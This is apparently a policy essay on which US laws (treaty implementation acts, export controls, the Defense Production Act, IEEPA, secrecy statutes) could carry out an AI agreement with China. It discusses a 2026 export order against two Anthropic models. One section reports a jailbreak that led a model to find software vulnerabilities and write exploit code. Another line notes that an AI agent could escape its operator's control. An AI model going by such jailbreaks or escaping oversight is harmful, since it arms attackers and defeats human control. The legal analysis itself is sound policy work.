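With the nuclear protocol, by contrast, Congress passed the act, the agencies wrote their regulations and the companies' first reports fell due before President Bush ratified. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. The United States wasn't bound until then, more than ten years after signing, so the delay never put it in breach.

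Beijing would presumably prefer that an AI agreement follow the same sequence as the nuclear one, with nothing taking effect until both countries had their laws ready. That would protect China from complying alone, but a delay of ten and a half years would be very long for this industry, in which OpenAI is only about 11 years old.

The law didn't require such long delays, since Congress could have passed both acts in a month. The Arms Control Association attributed the late chemical regulations to years of disputes between agencies. In the nuclear case, the Senate required the president to certify that procedures were in place to protect national security information, so half a dozen agencies had to write rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*. An AI agreement might move faster if people were more frightened, but it would also require more of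 companies. The chemical plants kept making ink and fire retardants, so these precedents cover only the easier of the five commitments, reporting and access.

### Warrants and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, and the Senate wanted that protection spelled out. It consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997). One condition concerned search warrants, and Congress wrote the details into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

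Under the Act, officials must first ask the plant's owner for permission, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. A challenge inspection, in which another country accuses the United States of a violation at a particular place, requires a criminal warrant with probable cause. A foreign government's suspicion alone may not be enough. The president can also refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security.

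Companies worried at least as much about spying. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, thought that some trade-off between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, though companies could reduce the risk by preparing. The Act deals with the problem in several ways:

- Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors can't look at financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data.
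- Samples can't leave the country for analysis.
- An FBI agent goes with every inspection team, while employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, presumably so that a treaty inspection doesn't turn into a pollution inspection.
- The public can't obtain a company's confidential information through a freedom-of-information request, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.
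- A company that loses a trade secret can sue the United States. If it makes a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it.

The nuclear act follows much the same pattern. *Consents, warrants, and complementary access* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code, uses exactly the same words to let owners withhold consent. Another section also bars inspectors from seeing research data. Washington also keeps inspectors away from anything of direct national security significance. It could do so because the protocol was "completely voluntary" for a nuclear-weapon state, according to congressional findings in the *U.S. Code*.

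These protections seem to have worked for chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) said that its inspections had produced no reported loss of confidential business information. This is encouraging, although the bureau had some interest in saying so because it ran the inspections, and a company might never learn that an inspector had taken something.

The same rules would cause problems if they were copied directly into an AI agreement, though. Much of what a frontier developer knows about a training run is research data, and an inspector who couldn't see it would struggle to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one. AI secrets are also easier to carry away. A chemist who walks through a plant may learn a few techniques, but someone who copies the model weights has the product. The fines would also be too small. Obstructing a chemical inspection carries a fine of up to $25,000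 a day, or about $9 million over a year, which a large AI company could easily pay. The chemical act also provides for court orders and prison, which would be more likely to make a company comply.

American compliance also depended partly on funding for staff to escort inspectors. Congress had already passed the law, but in its first year of compliance the Commerce Department was short of money, so it planned to host only one OPCW team at a time and fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted.

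### Joining without asking Congress

The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote or a new law. The convention is a global treaty that restricts mercury mining, trade and emissions, as well as products containing mercury. The United States signed it and deposited its formal acceptance on 6 November 2013, according to the EPA's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, and was the first country to join. President Obama didn't ask the Senate for approval, which the National Law Review, in *United States Ratifies Convention Restricting Use, Emissions, and Handling of Mercury*, called highly unusual. The State Department, quoted by UNEP (2013), explained that the United States could meet its obligations "under existing legislative and regulatory authority".

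Together with the court cases, this suggests that a president can carry out alone only the parts of an agreement that existing statutes already let him order, except in the unusual case of old claims against foreign governments. He can join an agreement in a day if existing law is enough, but otherwise he has to go to Congress and may wait for years.

Most agreements rely partly on existing law and partly on new legislation. American officials carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention's import limits under the emergency-powers statute that Carter had used against Iran, and its export limits under existing export laws. None of these laws let them make a factory open its records to the OPCW, so reporting and inspection had to wait for the 1998 act. An AI agreement would probably divide in a similar way. The president can warn Beijing about an incident he already knows about without a statute,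 but he needs one to make a company tell him about it. Whether the existing export and emergency laws would let him do more, such as keep a model off the market, depends on their wording.

The test also affects what negotiators ask for. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in 2015, American officials found that a draft clause said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide emissions targets. They had expected "should", and they had the word changed because a binding target might have needed Senate approval. In Putnam's terms, they changed the draft to keep it within the domestic win-set, the set of agreements that could win approval at home.

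Agreements tailored like this are easy to carry out partly because they may not change much. An American company that handled mercury had roughly the same duties the day after the United States joined as the day before. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned against counting this shallow kind of compliance as success. An agreement like this can still be worth having if it gets other countries to adopt rules that Americans already follow.

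Existing authority can also turn out to be weaker than a president thought. In 2015, less than two years after Obama joined the mercury treaty, the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost when it decided to regulate mercury from power plants. The agency's main rule on that mercury stayed in force while it fixed the error, so the ruling did little harm. A company fighting an order to stop training would hope for a ruling that blocked the order immediately.

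### What a later president can undo

The Constitution describes how a president makes a treaty but not how one ends. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed Congress's consent. Presidents have since acted as if they don't need it. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but no court has tested it.

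A Senate treaty is hard to enter but, in practice, not much harder to leave than the other kinds of promise. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, Trump took the United States out, Biden brought it back in, and Trump took it out again. When Trump quit the Iran deal in 2018, he didn't legally have to give notice. A binding agreement can at least require notice, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did with its six-month period. In an AI agreement, six months might cover a fair part of a training run.

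An implementing act lasts longer because only Congress can repeal it, so it would stay in force if a president withdrew from the treaty. But Congress can make a statute depend on the treaty, as it partly did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, the government has to show a judge that the convention is in force for the United States. If a president withdrew, inspectors could no longer carry out routine inspections of a plant without the company's consent.

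Beijing would prefer duties that survived an American withdrawal. Washington would have good reason to refuse, because it would want to release its own companies quickly if China cheated. A compromise might be to keep the duties in force for a fixed period after withdrawal, long enough for the other side to notice and respond.

A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app barred from American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then repeatedly extended that instruction while he arranged a sale. The law still affected Apple and Google, which kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't face penalties.

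## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used an export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening. This is the only time Washington has used existing law to withdraw a frontier model, so it is the best evidence of what a president can do to an AI company without going to Congress.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week before the release, Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before they came out. Developers could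 choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told chief executive Dario Amodei that the company needed permission before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. That included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours. Its older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating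 them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that a bipartisan group of lawmakers wrote to Lutnick two days later to demand the legal and technical basis for the order, but it hadn't confirmed who signed the lawmakers' letter.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down. Legion had built its product around Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic didn't join the suit, and its spokesperson said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly.

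On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic gave more detail in its announcement, saying it would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and set aside computing power for it.

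### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

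Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

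If those results are right, the order did very little to keep this capability from China, where a company was already offering it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. A company might do that to fix a real vulnerability or to satisfy worried officials, so the filter doesn't show who was right.

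There may have been another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

Hoefer also distinguished two tests for whether a model needs controlling. Anthropic was asking whether Fable let an attacker do anything that other available models didn't. A government might instead ask only whether a model has a dangerous capability, because nobody can take the capability back once it has spread. Nearly every frontier model would fail that stricter test. The US government hasn't published a standard, so other developers can't tell from this case what would get their own models withdrawn. An agreement with China would have to settle on a standard.

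### From a statute to a letter

The legal route that Commerce took has four parts.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Export Administration Regulations apply this power to software and technical information as well as physical goods.
2. Commerce usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have put model weights on the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.
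3. Commerce can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. There is no public notice or comment period, and the letter takes effect immediately.
4. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

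Commerce has regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It normally keeps these letters secret, which would make it hard for a foreign government to check what Washington had ordered. The breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

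Commerce required a licence for both models and did not formally ban them, but for a product with hundreds of millions of users, the requirement amounted to a ban. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explained that Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign national who used the models.

One of the two provisions the letter cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Legion's Canadian programmers, for example, were covered despite having no apparent link to military intelligence in the listed countries.

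The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is a better fit because a new frontier model could plausibly qualify. But the controls would still apply only to exports, and it isn't clear that anything was exported.

### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on whether Commerce was trying to control the model's weights, its outputs, or any use of it.

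Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a model like Fable stay on the company's servers, and customers never receive them. A control on weights would stop Anthropic from sending a copy abroad and would apply to any foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein noted that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

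The June order went further and covered any use of the models by foreigners. For this to be a deemed export, Anthropic must have "released" technology to its users. In a 2016 rule, Commerce's export bureau explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access isn't enough. The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A Fable user sends a prompt and reads the reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

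Commerce could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this.

The essay answers by analogy to the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. Giving a foreign national source code can be a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. If sharing object code isn't a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why letting someone use a model should be a release because they might distill it.

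The distillation argument has some merit, though, because a company that distils a model does get some of what export controls are supposed to protect. But the argument supports limiting customers who send suspiciously large numbers of prompts much better than it supports banning every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers might themselves be technology. The regulations define technology to include information "necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, and controlled items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might qualify, and the company plainly releases an answer to the person who asked for it. The Harvard Law Review essay objected that the letter named the models but no particular answers. Commerce would also be controlling answers the model hadn't given yet, which looks like mere potential access.

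Most of the model's answers aren't technology, even if some are. Rozenshtein recognised that to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. A court would then have to decide whose account of the jailbreak was right.

Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption in section 734.7 of the regulations for software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay called this plausible, but it seems doubtful for these two models, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable without publishing the model itself and had given Mythos only to selected partners. The exemption fits open weights much better, so export law is probably weakest against open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo.

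These arguments suggest that the order went further than the current regulations allow. A narrower order covering only the weights would have been much easier to defend. Commerce wrote the definition of "release" and could try to change it, but how far it could go would depend on the statute.

### What the House thought the law said

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. At the time, Commerce didn't consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items.

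The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, a Democrat who backed the bill, said a little more cautiously that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access.

A company challenging the June order would quote Lawler to argue that the House had little reason to pass the bill if Commerce could already control remote use. The inference isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, and courts give limited weight to what one chamber later thinks an older statute means. The House debate was also mostly about Chinese firms renting advanced chips, not people using chatbots. Congress once rejected a power to seize steel mills, but it has neither rejected nor granted a power to control remote access.

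The bill stalled in the Senate, which doesn't appear to have passed it. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December, and it went to the Banking Committee. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to close the "loophole". The next day, two House members introduced a separate bill that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Lawmakers were therefore still trying to close a gap in Commerce's power over remote access to chips two weeks after the department had claimed the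 power to control remote use of a model.

If the *Remote Access Security Act* became law, the legal weakness in the June order would mostly disappear. Under the version the House passed, Commerce could require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The wording seems to cover a foreign student in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia, though it does not cover Americans.

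### Why Anthropic obeyed

No court ruled on the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. People can therefore still disagree about whether Washington bound Anthropic or Anthropic merely decided not to fight.

Anthropic didn't want to comply. According to Sacks, it had already refused an informal request to fix or pull Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. Those requests had failed, but Anthropic complied with the letter within a few hours. The letter may also have influenced other companies. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief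 executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal".

Anthropic, however, had unusually strong reasons to avoid a fight. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove thought that open hostility with the administration could get in the way of the sale. Anthropic also agreed with part of the government's aim. In its statement on the night of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. A company that rejected this power altogether might have sued right away.

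Anthropic was willing to sue the government, and was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But the law gave it reasons to obey the export order before challenging it. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. A well-advised company might have complied even if it expected to win eventually.

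The case is therefore good evidence that Washington can get a model off the market quickly, but weak evidence that it could keep one off for a year. A limit in an agreement with China might have to last that long, and the company would then have much more to gain from suing. Its customers could sue too, as Legion did after 11 days. If a judge suspended the order, Beijing would see a dangerous model go back on sale after the president had promised to withhold it, which would be a case of involuntary defection.

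### Using export law to carry out a deal

The Export Control Reform Act would give the president one useful argument, because its stated purposes include restricting exports when necessary to fulfil the country's "declared international obligations". A binding agreement with Beijing would probably count as such an obligation, but the September 2026 arrangement might not, because it looks like a political commitment. Either way, the Act lets Commerce control only exports, which leaves large gaps.

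| Commitment | What export law could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Demand reports in return for a licence or for lifting a control | No general duty on every developer |
| Government testing before release | Hold back foreign access until officials have tested the model | A model for Americans only needs no export licence |
| Securing weights and controlling users | Restrict sending weights abroad or releasing them to foreign staff | Foreigners' remote use is legally doubtful, and Americans' use is outside the law |
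| Withholding or withdrawing a model | Force a company to cut off foreign users | The company can keep serving Americans if it can tell them apart |
| Limiting or stopping training | Restrict foreign researchers' access to controlled technology | American staff can carry on training |

The June shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship. The letter didn't stop the company from serving Americans, and the partial easing on 26 June similarly returned Mythos to a chosen set of American organisations. Businesses that use these models now have a reason to learn which of their users are foreign, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised them to find out. As those checks improve, the same letter would probably have less effect inside the United States. Losing every foreign customer would still hurt, and some companies might decide that a model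 wasn't worth selling only at home. But if the agreement is meant to keep a dangerous model out of use, letting only Americans run it would still break the agreement, and an AI agent can escape its operator's control as easily in the United States as anywhere else.

The order mattered for reporting and testing mainly as a bargaining tool. Anthropic promised to do both for its future models because Commerce threatened something that would have hurt the company far more. The same method might work on other developers, but each "is informed" letter applies only to the company that receives it. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If Commerce imposed terms only on Anthropic, the United States wouldn't be delivering an industry-wide commitment.

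Export law gives the government the least control over training. A company that trains a model in Texas, with American staff and its own computers, exports nothing. Commerce could make it harder for foreign researchers to take part, which would slow down companies that depend on them, but it couldn't order everyone else to stop. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce restrict foreigners who rent American chips to train models, but an American company could still train on its own chips.

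## Other federal powers that already exist

Export law barely restricts what companies do inside the United States, but several other statutes apply there. Congress wrote them to supply the army, pressure foreign enemies, protect military computers from sabotage and keep bomb designs secret, so government lawyers would have to argue that the old wording also covers AI.

### The Defense Production Act

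Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders first. A president can use its main powers when he considers them necessary for the "national defense", a term that now includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the President issue priority orders, which a company has to accept and fill before its other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop making a product or forbid it to use particular facilities.

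Priority orders compel a company to supply goods or services, so they are a poor tool for restraining one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned in February 2026 that he might use the Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to drop the bans. Anthropic could have made a decent case against such an order, because Commerce's regulations normally let a supplier turn down a customer who won't accept its usual terms of sale or who wants something it doesn't supply. Commerce can override those exceptions, however.

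The allocation power has tighter conditions. The regulations reserve it mainly for shortages that priority orders can't fix. A president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't meet defence needs any other way without seriously disrupting that market.

Section 705 lets the government demand information. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act to order Commerce to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Companies would have to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

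Commerce ran a trial survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September that would require quarterly reports. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had adopted the rule.

No developer appears to have challenged the reports in court, probably because reporting cost much less than suing. Critics said Biden was using a law about production to regulate safety, but no judge ruled on the argument. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, including studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Questions about chips and data centres fit that purpose easily, but regular safety reports from a company that sells nothing to the military fit it less well. The government could still argue that it needs to know which models are reliable enough to buy.

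Section 705 also lets officials inspect a company's "premises or property". A model is property, so the government might argue that testing one is a form of inspection. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck as saying that existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". The inspection power could be such a basis, but the argument is untested, and the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 expressly avoids creating any mandatory licensing or clearance.

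Section 705 has other weaknesses for an agreement with China. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, though an executive could also go to prison for a year. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials can't share its information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. He would have to decide this before giving Beijing confidential details of an American company's accident. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

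### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, usually called IEEPA, is the law behind most American sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

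The Act suits rules about foreign customers. In January 2024 Commerce proposed using it to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June export order notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. According to the same essay, the emergency declared in 2019 over foreign technology in American networks would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, because the 2019 declaration was about technology coming into the country.

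Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for this reason. Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The argument is fairly strong for the answers, which people read, but weaker for the weights, which nobody can read in any ordinary sense. The exemption covers only imports and exports, so it would be little use to a company that just wanted to train a model in Texas.

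A government lawyer might argue that foreign shareholders in that company give foreigners an interest in its data centres, so the president could forbid the company to use its own computers. But shareholders don't ordinarily own a company's equipment, and the Treasury generally freezes a company's property because of its owners only when people under sanctions own at least half of the company. The president would also have to explain how a threat that arises in Texas comes from abroad. He could say that foreign spies might steal the finished model, but that risk would justify better security much more easily than a halt.

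In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Act, ruling 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the president's power to "regulate ... importation" doesn't authorise tariffs. Trump had relied on that phrase to impose tariffs on most of the world, and the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Federalist Society notes in a summary that the Act lists nine things a president may do, and that imposing tariffs isn't one of them.

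The ruling makes courts less likely to read a vague word in the Act broadly enough to authorize a major new policy. Its effect on an order to stop an activity is less clear, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs the Act uses to grant powers. The government could accept the Court's reasoning on tariffs and still argue that the Act lets it ban a transaction. It would then have to show a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, which seem to be the main obstacles to using the Act against a domestic training run.

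### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Hegseth didn't use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A few days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

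| Statute | Court | Early ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | 26 March: suspended the Pentagon's measures | 27 August: for Anthropic |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the reasons to Congress.

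Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic wasn't a supply-chain risk in this sense, because the law was about covert sabotage and the company had argued openly over contract terms. The Pentagon's only explanation was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Its author was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the regulations assign the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

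The government had already appealed the March order, according to an Anthropic court brief (2026). After Lin's August ruling, the Pentagon told the Washington court that the second designation was a separate action under a different statute (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

The Washington judges agreed with the Pentagon on the second designation. They found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson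 dissented. She didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their military work.

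Neither statute lets the Pentagon regulate what Anthropic sells to anyone else. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which the company could afford to lose. Hegseth's wider ban was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and law firms warned military contractors that it might be best to rethink their relationships with the company. The ban could therefore put pressure on Anthropic even without a legal basis, at least for the four weeks before Lin suspended it.

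The government can use its spending more conventionally to support an agreement with China, by buying only from developers that report incidents and submit models for testing. Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers. But these conditions wouldn't bind companies that turn down federal contracts or have no federal customers.

The majority in the Washington ruling objected that Anthropic built restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. An agreement with China might require American companies to build restrictions into their models, and on that reasoning the Pentagon might treat a company that complied as a supply-chain risk. The US government would have to settle that conflict among its own agencies before it could promise much to China.

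### Secrecy laws

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The department dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

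The Act could plausibly cover the weights of a model that someone had trained on secret bomb designs. A harder case is a general model that can work out part of a design from ordinary physics. The government would say the weights contain the secret, while the company would say the secret doesn't exist until somebody asks the right question and the model answers. If the government won, it would have a good argument for keeping the weights private and blocking certain answers, but not for stopping other uses of the model. The Act also wouldn't apply to models that are dangerous because they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

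The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone files a patent application. If a defence agency thinks that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it.

A frontier developer can avoid a secrecy order by not filing a patent application. Companies usually protect model weights as trade secrets, and weights probably aren't patentable anyway, though a new training method might be. A secrecy order on such a method could stop the company from publishing it, but the company could still use it privately to train the model that worried the government.

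### What a company would argue in court

A company fighting one of these orders would probably begin with the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. An order to halt frontier training would rely on statutes that don't mention AI, and it would affect an industry that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

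In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote a sentence that the company could usefully quote: "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes." He said much the same about foreign affairs, according to Reason (2026). But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him in relying on the doctrine. The three Democratic appointees joined the part of his opinion that rejected the tariffs based on the statute's ordinary meaning (SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026)).

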